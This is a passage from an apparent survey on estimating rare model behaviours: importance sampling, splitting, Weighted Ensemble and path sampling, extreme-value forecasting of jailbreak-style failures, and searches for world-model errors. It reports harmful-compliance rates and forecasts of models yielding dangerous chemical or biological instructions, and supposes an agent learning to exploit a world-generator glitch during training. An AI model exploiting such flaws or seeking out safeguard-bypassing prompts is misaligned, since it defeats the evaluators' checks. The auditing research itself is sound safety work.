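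Language models are a good test of rare-event estimation methods because for some events we can find the right answer independently. One such event is that a certain word appears somewhere in the next 50 tokens. In each ordinary run, we add up the probabilities that the model gave this word at each step, stopping once the word has appeared. The average over many runs is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, and every run contributes to it, even if the word never appears. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal et al., 2026) measured a probability of 4 in a billion this way to within 0.74%, using about a million runs. Counting appearances would have taken more than four trillion runs to reach the same precision.

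Earlier tests were narrower. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes one by the Alignment Research Center in which the rare output was a single token.

### An altered model as the proposal

Yang and colleagues estimate how often a fixed model, given a fixed prompt, produces a specified kind of text. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model trained to produce that kind of text more often, with a penalty that keeps its token probabilities close to the original's. They then freeze the copy, sample new texts from it, and compute the importance weights from the two models' token probabilities.

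Two things can make such an estimate imprecise. Let r be the share of draws that are hits, and let D be the variance of the weights among the hits, divided by the square of their average. The variance of the estimate from N draws is then

(p²/N) · ((1 − r)/r + D/r)

The first term is large when hits are scarce, and the second is large when their weights are uneven. In the earlier example with a normal distribution centred at 4, r is one half and D is about 1.75. The first term is then 1 and the second is about 3.5, which add up to the 4.5 found before.

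Uneven weights come from *under-coverage*, where the proposal gives too little probability to some of the ways the event can happen. A word can appear early or late in a text, after many different beginnings. If the copy learns to produce it mostly in one kind of sentence, other sentences containing it become rare in the sample and get very large weights. Small differences also compound over a long text. If the copy makes each token of a natural 50-token text 10% less likely than the original does, the text's weight grows by a factor of 194.

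During training, Yang and colleagues monitor the effective sample size and strengthen the penalty when the weights become too uneven, but this measure doesn't account for sentences that the copy never produces.

They tested the method on 319 events with two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Google's Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). They measured the factor by which each estimate missed the true value, and scored the method by the factor that 95% of repeated estimates stayed within. The usual measure, squared relative error, can make a method look accurate even if its estimates are nearly always far too low, because an estimate of almost zero has an error of about 1, while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81.

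For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in texts of 50 tokens, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 texts to come within a factor of ten, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. Training takes a lot of computing time, but even with training included, the method reduced total computing time about 950-fold. With 128 texts per estimate, it came within a factor of about 15 for events as rare as a few in a billion. Variants of the cross-entropy method gave no measurable gain on the 50-token events.

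The probabilities of events that involve several words were harder to estimate. The table shows how many ten-token texts GPT-2 Small had to generate for an estimate within a factor of ten.

| Words that must appear | Probability | Ordinary texts | Texts from the proposal | Saving in computing time, training included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, people, in that order | 103 in a million | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 times |
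| the, was, village, in that order | 5.8 in a million | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times |
| the, was, connect, in that order | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| the, was, village, in any order | 81 in a million | 37,162 | 640 | 0.6 times |
| the, was, connect, in any order | 3.7 in a million | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 times |

A saving below 1 means ordinary sampling was more efficient. The gains in the last two rows are probably smaller because three words can appear in six orders, and the proposal has to cover all of them.

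These are the best-checked estimates of very rare events in any learned generator discussed so far, but the events suit the method unusually well. A program can recognise a word without error, and the model's own probability for the word provides a clear signal for training the proposal. The error grew when Yang and colleagues used a proposal trained for one word to estimate events that only partly overlapped with it. Harmful behaviour is harder to recognise and to steer towards, and there is seldom a reference value to check the estimate against. According to Yang and colleagues, an earlier importance sampling method, from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful outputs with probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

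### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of less rare ones, and it needs no altered model or weights for individual tokens. Suppose the event has a probability of 1 in a million, and every run that reaches it first passes two intermediate levels. One run in 100 reaches the first level, one in 100 of those reaches the second, and one in 100 of those reaches the event.

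1. Start 1,000 runs. About ten reach the first level, and the rest are dropped.
2. Copy each of the ten 100 times at the point where it reached the level, and continue the copies with fresh random numbers. About ten of these 1,000 copies reach the second level.
3. Copy and continue those ten in the same way. About ten of the new copies reach the event.

The estimate is the product of the three shares, 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million. The search used 3,000 runs, most of them partial, and found about ten examples. With 3,000 ordinary runs, the chance of finding even one would be about 0.3%.

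Ten successes per stage give only a rough estimate. If all runs that reach a level have the same chance of going further, reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 30,000 runs per stage, or 90,000 in all. A random audit would need 100 million. Using smaller steps reduces the number of runs, and six stages of probability 1 in 10 would need about 32,000 in all. In practice, some runs that reach a level are much more likely to go further than others. Because all the later copies descend from a few ancestors, an unlucky set of ancestors can ruin the estimate.

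If a generator draws all its random numbers at the start, copying a run is useless because every copy will be identical to its parent. *Subset simulation*, a form of splitting from structural engineering, solves this by slightly changing each copy's random numbers. It rejects any change that takes the run back below the current level, and accepts the others by a rule that keeps the sample in its natural proportions. It usually sets each level from the results of the previous stage, as the cross-entropy method does.

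Researchers have begun to apply such stages to language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a series of increasingly severe events, chosen as the search proceeds. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to a model's activations (the numbers computed inside it) instead of its text. It draws these activations from a fitted distribution, and any mismatch with the real distribution biases the estimate.

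### Weighted Ensemble sampling

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a related method from physics. Weighted Ensemble sampling shifts sampling effort towards promising partial texts but keeps some unpromising ones, each weighted by the probability it represents.

Suppose we start 100 texts, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, 98 look harmless and two look like they may turn toxic. The algorithm sorts them into a harmless group and a suspect group, then draws 50 texts from each in proportion to their weights. This drops some harmless texts and copies the two suspect ones many times. Each group keeps its total weight, so each text in the harmless group now has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each text in the suspect group has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. The original model then continues all 100 texts.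 If five texts end up toxic, all from the suspect group, the estimated probability of toxic output is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

The estimate is unbiased however the texts are grouped, because regrouping never changes a group's total weight and every token comes from the original model. Bad grouping does increase the variance. The toxicity score of a story's first few words is a poor predictor of how the story ends, so Liu and colleagues group early texts by the model's internal activations and switch to the toxicity score later.

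The main test used a small model trained on children's stories. In about a million ordinary samples, the model continued one of the prompts with a toxic story at a rate of 12.4 per million. Each estimate in the table used 14,336 samples and is given in events per million.

| Grouping | Average estimate | Scatter of one estimate | Efficiency compared with ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, then toxicity score (best version) | 12.9 | 20.0 | 2.2 times |
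| Toxicity score only | 18.6 | 47.9 | 0.4 times |
| Random groups | 21.4 | 70.0 | 0.2 times |

The gain was small at best, and using the score alone was worse than not steering. The best version returned zero in only about 3% of runs, while ordinary sampling with the same budget would return zero in 84%. But the scatter of its estimates is larger than their average, so most were probably too low and a few much too high. Their close agreement with the reference is partly luck, because the reference rests on only 13 toxic stories. Estimates from two methods with learned proposals scattered even more widely: the method of Angell and colleagues and the one in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which learns to predict which partial texts will succeed.

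Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, complies with harmful requests. They used 1,024 responses for each estimate and repeated each estimate five times. The last column comes from the formula for ordinary sampling.

| Type of request | Rate in 10,000 ordinary responses | Average estimate | Scatter | Scatter expected from 1,024 ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
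| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 0.52 points | 0.50 points |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 0.76 points | 0.60 points |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.07 points | 0.16 points |

Weighted Ensemble sampling beat the learned proposals here, but for the two more common behaviours ordinary sampling would have done at least as well. The gain for illegal goods looks real, though five repetitions are too few to measure it.

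Weighted Ensemble also lets auditors reuse the same texts when they change their definition of failure, as they often do, because its sample represents everything the model writes. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event about seven times as common. Estimates from the existing Weighted Ensemble samples were off by 1% to 14%. Those from the learned proposals were about 60% too low, because the proposals had concentrated on the original, narrower event.

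### Path sampling

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that repeatedly revises a finished text. At each step, the algorithm cuts the text at a random point and has the model write a new ending. If the new text has a higher score S, the algorithm keeps it. If the score is lower, the algorithm keeps the new text with probability e^(−β × the drop in S) and otherwise returns to the old one. With β = 1, it keeps a text that scores 2 points lower about 14% of the time.

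In the long run, this random walk visits texts in proportion to their ordinary probability times e^(βS), the exponential tilt from the previous section. The algorithm doesn't require the token probabilities, because the model under study also generates the endings, so its probabilities cancel in the acceptance rule. Dorman and colleagues run the walk at ten increasing values of β and combine the results with some ordinary samples. Some texts are plausible at several values of β, so the tilted distributions overlap, which makes it possible to recover the original distribution.

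Dorman and colleagues studied a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories. They asked how often it produces text that is very hard to read, as measured by a readability index based on word and sentence length. Path sampling and ordinary sampling each generated about 400 million tokens. Path sampling reached probability densities several orders of magnitude lower, with much narrower error margins in the tails. However, some of the tail estimates changed by nearly their own size when the researchers doubled the length of the walks, so they consider these estimates right only to within an order of magnitude.

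The search also found a kind of text that nobody had specified. The least readable stories repeated one syllable dozens of times, as in the character name "Trurururu", and the model gave many of these stories a high probability. A designer who expected unreadable text to consist of long scientific words would have searched for the wrong kind of text.

This experiment has no independent values for the far tails. Yang and colleagues later ran path sampling on five of their single-word events, with somewhat more computing time than they gave their own method. The table gives events per million texts.

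| Reference | Iterative Unalignment | Path sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 616 | 619 | 600 |
| 11.5 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.78 | 2.42 | no hits |
| 0.118 | 0.094 | no hits |
| 0.0144 | 0.0129 | no hits |

Path sampling failed for events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Rewriting the end of a text seldom produces one particular rare word, and a walk that has never found the word can still pass the usual test of whether it has run long enough. Yang and colleagues used the same values of β for every event, so tuning β to each word might have worked better. Path sampling is better suited to scores that change gradually, such as readability, than to the presence or absence of a word.

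### Forecasting from a small set of prompts

Each estimate above covers a single prompt, but a company that releases a model must consider millions of different prompts. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts by users.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict such failures by extrapolation. For each prompt in a small test set, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the probability that a response to the prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that has never caused a failure may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, so measuring this probability gives the tester more information than recording a pass.

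Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues assume that this holds for the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

where p is a prompt's elicitation probability. The logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ is then a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

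On this line, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million, and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. The logarithm has halved, which means the probability has gone to its square root, so the forecast is 1 in 100 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 10 for the worst of 100,000. A test with 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no failures.

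The researchers tried this on prompts that ask Claude models for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. But some forecasts were far off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50.

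The extreme-value forecasts, which fit a line to the top ten scores, were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Its errors were much worse when it forecast the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above a set level. Those forecasts were off by three to four orders of magnitude on average, compared with about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the extreme-value method. Typical prompts dominate the fit of a normal distribution, and they don't predict the worst ones well.

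The combined risk from many prompts can be high even when the worst prompt is unlikely to cause a failure. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk based on 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete responses and searched them for a revealing keyword. The average forecast error for the worst prompt fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. This is encouraging, but these elicitation probabilities were much higher, and the forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts.

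The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test set. Jones and colleagues did not test it on prompts from a different distribution, and people who want to misuse a model will change their prompts until something works. A kind of prompt that makes up one in a million of the total would also be missing from the test set, so it would not affect the line. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the straight line may reflect how harmful the prompts in a collection are more than how a model's outputs vary in a given situation. In the notation for world generators, Jones and colleagues extrapolate over the prompts c, whereas the other methods in this section fix c and study the random numbers z.

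### What each method needs from a generator

| Method | Step probabilities | Restartable partial runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with an altered model | Needed for both models | Not needed | Needed to train the proposal |
| Splitting | Not needed | Needed | Needed for partial runs |
| Subset simulation | Not needed | Not needed, but the searcher must control the random numbers | Needed for complete runs |
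| Weighted Ensemble sampling | Not needed | Needed | Any grouping is valid, but a poor one wastes effort |
| Path sampling | Not needed | Needed | Needed for complete runs |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Useful for measuring elicitation probabilities cheaply | Not needed | Not needed |

Some generators write the code of a game or simulation, which is then run to create the world. If a language model writes the code, its token probabilities are available and all these methods apply in principle. However, unfinished programs are hard to score because they usually don't run. Path sampling avoids this problem by scoring only finished programs, but a new ending will often break the code.

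A generator that builds each frame from tokens has step probabilities like those of a language model. A diffusion model lacks these probabilities, but the searcher can weight its noise instead, as in the previous section.

Splitting, Weighted Ensemble sampling and path sampling seem well suited to a frame-by-frame generator such as Genie 2. The searcher would save a session after 30 seconds, including the agent's state and anything else the generator keeps in memory, and continue it several times with fresh noise. A user who can only type into a text box can't do this unless the service lets users save and branch sessions.

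Splitting also requires events that develop gradually. A flood that rises over a minute passes through many intermediate levels. But if a ghost appears between one frame and the next without any earlier sign, all partial runs are equally promising, so copying some of them doesn't help.

Extreme-value forecasting requires the least from the generator, but it could be very slow. A language model can compute the probability of a given answer without generating it, whereas an auditor of a world generator would have to run each prompt many times to estimate the probability of a tail world. Running 1,000 test prompts for 100 two-minute sessions each would take 139 days on one machine. Even then, most prompts with an elicitation probability below 1 in 100 would produce no tail worlds, and the auditor would need at least ten prompts that did.

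## Finding rare errors in learned world models

A *world model* predicts what will happen next in an environment, given an agent's actions. World generators such as Genie are world models, but robots and game-playing programs also use smaller ones to plan. A planning program uses its model to predict the results of several plans, then carries out the one that looks best. If the predictions are badly wrong in some rare situation, the program may choose a bad plan, even if the model is accurate on average.

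Many world models imitate an environment that is itself a simulator. A searcher can run the same actions in the model and the simulator and measure how far apart the results are. This makes prediction errors easier to search for than most rare worlds, because nobody has to judge the output by eye.

### Valid inputs and their risk

*Where World Models Break* describes a search for inputs that cause large prediction errors. The search uses only *valid natural inputs*, which are starting conditions or opening actions that pass fixed checks and enter the environment through its ordinary interface. For example, the search may move an object to another permitted place but may not edit the camera image.

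In the main test, PushT, an agent pushes a block towards a goal. Each input has six numbers, two coordinates each for the agent, the block and the goal. Each number can take five values, which gives 15,625 combinations. The researchers removed those in which the agent or the goal was less than 80 pixels from the block, which left 12,016.

They ran each selected input with eight random seeds, both in the simulator and in the world model LeWorldModel. The model takes three frames as input and predicts three later ones. A small network, the *probe*, estimates the objects' positions from the model's internal representation. The error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true states at the last predicted frame.

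The risk of an input is its *conditional value at risk*, the average of its worst outcomes, which here are the worst 40% of eight runs, rounded up to four. If the eight errors are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.0, the conditional value at risk is 1.4, the average of the last four, while the ordinary average is 0.85. The ordinary average would partly hide an input that goes wrong only half the time, and the maximum, 2.0, would depend on a single run.

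The search score is this risk minus a penalty for runs in which the agent hardly touches or moves the block.

### How BasinLens chooses inputs

The search method, BasinLens, combines a statistical model of the whole grid with small edits to the worst inputs found so far. The statistical model, a *Gaussian process*, predicts the risk of untried inputs from the results of nearby ones. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows with distance from the inputs already tried.

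1. Run three inputs picked at random.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all results so far. For each untried input, add 0.35 standard deviations to the predicted risk, and keep the 16 inputs with the highest totals.
3. Take the four worst inputs so far. List every valid untried input that differs from one of them in a single number. There are up to 24 such edits for each.
4. Merge the two lists and rank them by the total from step 2, with bonuses for inputs that come from a bad one, lie close to bad ones, or lie far from everything tried.
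5. Run the top input and return to step 2 until the budget is spent.

The Gaussian process can suggest inputs far from any found so far, but it measures distance as if all six numbers meant the same thing. Each edit changes only one number, so the new input is a recognisable variation on a known failure.

The researchers compared BasinLens with random search and with a search that uses the Gaussian process alone. They ran each method 64 times and counted how often it found an input with a score of at least 1.60.

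| Inputs tried per search | Random | Gaussian process | BasinLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| 32 | 4.7% | 23.4% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 10.9% | 40.6% | 54.7% |

Both guided methods clearly beat random search. The difference between them is less certain, and the researchers treat it as descriptive. In the 64 pairs of full-budget searches, BasinLens alone succeeded in 18 and the Gaussian process alone in 9, a split that chance would produce about 6% of the time. With smaller budgets, the Gaussian process was slightly ahead. The difference in average worst score favours BasinLens and is statistically clearer, but it is small (1.572 against 1.547).

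The random searches also give a rough idea of how rare these inputs are on the grid. A success rate of 10.9% with 64 tries implies that about 1 input in 550 passes the threshold, or roughly 20 of the 12,016. At that rate, random search would need about 440 tries to succeed as often as BasinLens does with 64. These estimates are imprecise because only seven random searches succeeded.

### Why the worst input looks worse than it is

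A measured risk is an average over eight runs, so it varies by chance from one set of runs to another. The input with the highest score of many usually has both a high true risk and a measurement that chance has pushed upward. If a searcher tries 64 inputs that all have a true risk of 1.0, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 1.23 on average.

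Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its average size:

overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. κ is how many standard deviations the largest score typically lies above the mean, about 2.3 for 64 normal random numbers. In the example, h² is zero and the overstatement is 0.23. If real differences accounted for half of the variance and σ stayed the same, the overstatement would be 0.12.

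The overstatement grows with the number of candidates. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured it for language-model systems by choosing the best of several versions and reporting its score on the same test questions used to choose it. The reported score was 1.5 percentage points too high with 3 versions and 4.0 points too high with 50. When two systems were equally good, the one with more versions to choose from appeared better 71% to 88% of the time. An auditor comparing two world generators has to watch for the same effect, because the one searched longer will tend to look worse.

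*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gives a less clear-cut example from a search for reward functions that help agents learn. All three finalists from an adaptive search scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower on fresh seeds, while three finalists from random search scored 0.02 to 0.11 higher. The winner's curse explains only the drops, and the researchers note that the new seeds may have differed in difficulty.

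### Fresh seeds and neighbouring inputs

The remedy is to freeze the list of selected inputs and rerun them with seeds that the search never used. The luck in the new runs is independent of the luck that got an input onto the list. This correction works only once, because if the searcher then picks the worst input from the new runs, that input's score is again too high.

*Where World Models Break* did this on a smaller grid of 576 inputs. BasinLens selected 27 inputs in 128 searches, and 24 of them had complete results. Their average risk on 16 fresh seeds was 1.311, compared with 1.186 for the simulator's default starting position, so the failures are repeatable but only about 11% worse than the default. Inputs selected by random search averaged 1.292 on fresh seeds, and those selected by the Gaussian process averaged 1.278, so BasinLens had little or no advantage over either method.

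In a second check, the researchers tested whether an input's neighbours, which differ from it by one grid step in one coordinate, also fail. They took the eight worst inputs from a grid of 3,510 and measured the average risk of each input and its neighbours, again with fresh seeds. They did the same for eight inputs with middling scores and eight chosen at random, then repeated the whole procedure with other seeds.

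| Centre of the neighbourhood | First set of seeds | Second set of seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Worst inputs found | 0.997 | 1.252 |
| Inputs with middling scores | 0.653 | 0.608 |
| Random inputs | 0.648 | 0.546 |

The risk around the worst inputs was 50% to 130% higher than around the other inputs. This is stronger evidence than the fresh-seed check, because most neighbours were not on the list of worst inputs. It also matters more in practice, since an agent is more likely to enter a region of failures than to hit a single bad starting position exactly.

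In TwoRooms, where an agent moves between two rooms, a different starting position raised the error in the agent's predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels. The predicted agent stopped while the real one kept moving. The probe's error rose only from 1.1 to 1.7 pixels, so the probe can't account for the failure. With another model, DINO-WM, the real agent passed through an opening in a wall in 92 of 900 layouts while the predicted agent stayed on the original side. The researchers had picked those 900 layouts from 7,560 as likely to reveal errors, so 92 in 900 doesn't estimate the model's overall failure rate.

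### Where ordinary search does as well

The researchers repeated the search with four other families of world models, adapting the method to each. The table gives the average of the worst error found. The units differ from row to row, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Model and environment | Inputs available | Inputs tried | Random | Gaussian process or similar | Search with edits |
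|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, PushT | 512 | 32 | 2.712 | 2.863 | 2.908 |
| JEPA-WM, maze | 480 | 16 | 4.935 | 4.042 | 5.113 |
| DIAMOND, Breakout | 128 | 16 | 1.693 | 2.320 | 1.815 |
| DIAMOND, Pong | 128 | 16 | 2.348 | 2.090 | 2.212 |
| IRIS, Breakout | 36 | 6 | 1.4400 | 1.4401 | 1.4400 |
| IRIS, Pong | 36 | 6 | 1.189 | 1.206 | 1.000 |

The search with edits did best on the first two but on none of the four Atari tests. With only four or eight searches per method, the Atari results are weak evidence about which method is best. The researchers suggest that edits help when the coordinates mean different things and interact, as the positions of an agent, a block and a goal do. They acknowledge that they can't be sure of the cause, because the model, task and error measure all changed together.

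The advantage over random search also depends on how rare the errors are. On a grid of 431 PushT inputs, the aim was to find one of the worst 5%, or about 22 inputs. Random search succeeded 82.8% of the time with 32 tries, as a simple probability calculation predicts, and BasinLens succeeded 80.3%. Two variants of BasinLens reached 96%, but when errors are this common and only one example is needed, trying a few dozen more random inputs would work just as well.

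### Natural does not mean common

*Where World Models Break* states that "validity does not imply prevalence." An input that the environment would accept may never occur in ordinary use. The estimate of 20 bad inputs in 12,016 applies to the researchers' evenly spaced grid. If a robot always starts in the same corner, its failure rate could be zero or 100%, depending on the corner. Converting the finding into a failure rate requires a base distribution over starting positions.

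Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, kept their search closer to ordinary use. They trained an adversary to play Minecraft in ways that a video world model predicts badly, and penalized it more the further its choices moved from those of a reference player trained on videos of people playing. With a weak penalty, the adversary mostly swung the camera about, which produces large errors but teaches little about the model. With stronger penalties, the searches found 27 combinations of actions that appeared neither in the human recordings nor in the reference player's runs. The penalty makes the failures more plausible but doesn't measure how often they happen.

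Güzel and colleagues then trained the world model on the failures. Its error on failures found by other adversaries fell from 0.83 to 0.68. The same amount of extra training on the reference player's runs lowered it to 0.73. They ran each setting only once.

Both methods need the real environment as a reference for what should have happened. An open-ended generator has no such reference. If a user asks Genie 4 for a courtyard with a watermelon on a plinth, no real courtyard shows where the watermelon should be after a minute. The searcher therefore has to rely on a judge.

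Much of BasinLens would still work with a judge, because the method needs only a score for each input. The searcher could describe a prompt by a few fields, such as place, weather, time of day and main object, and change one field at a time. Unlike tree search over seeds, this doesn't require control over the random numbers, so each run can use new ones. Running 64 prompts eight times each, in two-minute sessions, would take about 17 hours. The checks would also still work, although rerunning a prompt with new random numbers can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

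### Rules that random tests miss

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies world models written as program code. A language model reads the rules of a game and writes a program that implements them, and a planner uses the program to look ahead. The program is accepted for use only if it gives the same result as the real game for every move in a sample of random play-throughs.

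In small games with complete rules, programs that passed the test were also right, or very nearly so, in the positions that planners visited. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect a planner.

To find out when the test fails, Aguilar Martín added a rule to a chess-like game on a 5×5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Under the new rule, if both generals are still on the board after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. The description given to the language model omitted this rule, so the model's program scored such games as draws.

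Random players seldom last that long, and the rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games, or about 2.5%. If r is this share, a program without the rule passes a test of N random games with probability (1 − r)^N, the same formula as for a random audit that misses a tail world. This probability is 36% with 40 games, and lowering it to 5% takes 117 games.

Planners protect their generals, so their games reach the 100-move limit much more often than random players' games do. The share of planners' games that reached it was 28% in one measurement and 43% in another, 4 to 14 times the share for random players in the same measurements. Counting draws as half, a planner that didn't know the rule scored 40.4% against one that did, while a planner with the correct rules scored 49.5% against another with the correct rules. Yet the faulty model was right about more than 98% of the positions its planner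 visited.

In that experiment, the faulty model was a handwritten copy of the game without the rule. Aguilar Martín also had a language model write 20 programs from the incomplete description. Nine passed the test, and none of their samples contained a game that the rule had decided. Planners using these nine programs scored only 34.5%. The test rejected all ten programs whose samples contained such a game.

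The average harm from a missing rule is its cost in play multiplied by the chance that the test misses it:

expected harm = cost × (1 − r)^N

For the chess-like game and a test of 40 games, this is 9.1 percentage points times 0.36, or about 3.3 points. The expected harm is small if the test nearly always detects the rule, or if the rule seldom affects the result of a game. Rules that are both rare in random play and important in skilled play may be uncommon. Aguilar Martín tried five extra rules in Connect Four, and every one with a strong effect came up in at least 12% of random games. The 100-move rule was chosen because it is both rare in random play and important in skilled play.

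Language models from the GPT-5.4 family did not infer the missing rule from more examples, even after receiving 54 real moves that demonstrated it and revising their programs up to 12 times. When the description included the rule, they programmed it correctly on the first attempt. Aguilar Martín later noticed that the error messages had omitted the correct results and added them, but the models still failed to infer the rule in all 12 new trials. Stronger models may well infer it from examples.

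### Planners that seek out errors

In the chess-like game, planners reach the faulty region because good play leads there anyway. A planner can also reach a region *because* the model is wrong about it. It chooses the plan with the best predicted result, and a plan can look best because the model overrates it. This is the winner's curse again, with plans in place of test inputs. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that the planner's search determines which parts of a model matter most.

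*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that this is practically unavoidable when an agent can vary its action probabilities freely. The model will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order unless its ranking exactly matches the true one or it ranks all policies equal. This remains true even if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best.

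The theorem counts tiny reversals as well as disastrous ones, so the researchers also worked out how large they can be. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next state are never off by more than δ. The model and reality can't both prefer opposite policies by more than ε if the planner looks ahead fewer steps than

√(ε/δ)

With δ = 0.001, a planner that looks 10 steps ahead can have reversals no larger than about 0.1, which is 1% of the most it could earn. For a planner that looks 100 steps ahead, the limit is about 10, or 10% of the most it could earn. Small errors can therefore matter more over longer plans, though the actual reversals may be much smaller than these limits.

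*Where World Models Break* illustrates the practical effect with an experiment in which two controllers repeatedly chose among randomly generated plans for pushing the block. One ranked the plans by the world model's predictions and the other by running them in the simulator. The controller using the simulator moved the block 25% of the way to the goal on average with 8 plans, and 45% with 16. The controller using the world model pushed the block about 10% further from the goal in both cases.

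The four starting positions in that experiment were among the worst that BasinLens had found. In a further test, the gap between the controllers was 44 percentage points for high-risk starting positions, 47 for middling ones and 33 for random ones, so planning did not clearly suffer most where prediction errors were largest. Someone concerned with bad decisions should probably search for them directly, as adaptive stress testing searches for failures of a driver or an aircraft system.

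### Auditing with the agent that will use the world

Aguilar Martín built a second game, Beacon, to make the gap between random and skilled play as wide as possible. Each of the two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1. They take turns, making eight moves each. At every move, the player chooses between two actions, one of which is safe while the other loses immediately. The player's type determines which action is safe, so a careful opponent can deduce it from the moves. In the last round, both players guess each other's type.

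Aguilar Martín gave one planner a faulty model that deduces the wrong type only in the last round. A player who knows the rules always reaches that round, but two random players both survive to it with probability (1/2)^16, or 1 in 65,536. A test on 2,000 random games made 8,156 comparisons and found no error. The planner then lost all 1,200 of its games.

Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a planner with the correct rules exposed the error, producing four mismatches. A systematic search that followed the longest games first also found the error after examining 17 positions. Such a search is unusually easy in Beacon because every wrong move ends the game, leaving only one branch to follow, whereas in most games the number of branches grows exponentially.

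In some games with hidden information, random play covers the important regions. Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, has only 12 situations in which a player must decide, and 80 random games almost certainly reach all of them. In Leduc poker, a slightly larger game, random play also reached nearly every situation that skilled players reached. Skilled players tend to avoid the repeated raising that produces long betting sequences.

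The ratio between skilled and random play is an importance weight, with the planner's play as the base distribution and random play as the proposal. A Beacon game that reaches the last round has a weight of 65,536. Testing with random players is therefore importance sampling with a very poor proposal, and finding no errors this way is almost no evidence about what the planner will encounter.

Aguilar Martín gives a bound for tests that mix random games with games played by a trusted planner. If the planner plays a share λ of the N games and the model passes, then at 95% confidence the planner meets an error in at most 3/(λN) of its games. This is the rule of three applied to the planner's share. For Leduc poker with 8,000 games, half of them from the planner, the bound is 0.075%. With random games only, the worst-case bound for a skilled player is above 100% and therefore uninformative. The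 model must be finished before the test games are drawn, since otherwise its author could have fitted it to them. The bound also covers only the planner used in the test, because a different planner may reach different game states.

The agent's behavior helps determine a world generator's base distribution, so the results of an audit with one agent may not hold for another. Suppose a locked door vanishes if the player faces away for a while and then turns back, and casual players do this once in 100,000 sessions. An audit of 10,000 casual sessions will probably miss the error. But an agent rewarded for getting out of the room may discover it during a long training run and then use it in nearly every session.

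The auditor can check for this without a correct copy of the world, as long as a judge can recognise the fault. Inspecting a random sample of the agent's own sessions is enough, provided the auditor repeats the check during training, because the agent's behaviour keeps changing. Some sessions with other players are still worth including, in case the next agent learns to reach parts of the world that this one never visits.

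## Generating rare driving scenes by prompt

An auditor who inspects an agent's sessions sees only the situations that agent encounters. Developers of self-driving cars want to test their cars on events the cars have almost never encountered, and they can now create such events by describing them to a world generator. They can produce many rare scenes this way, but they can't learn from those scenes how often such events happen.

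### Scenes on request

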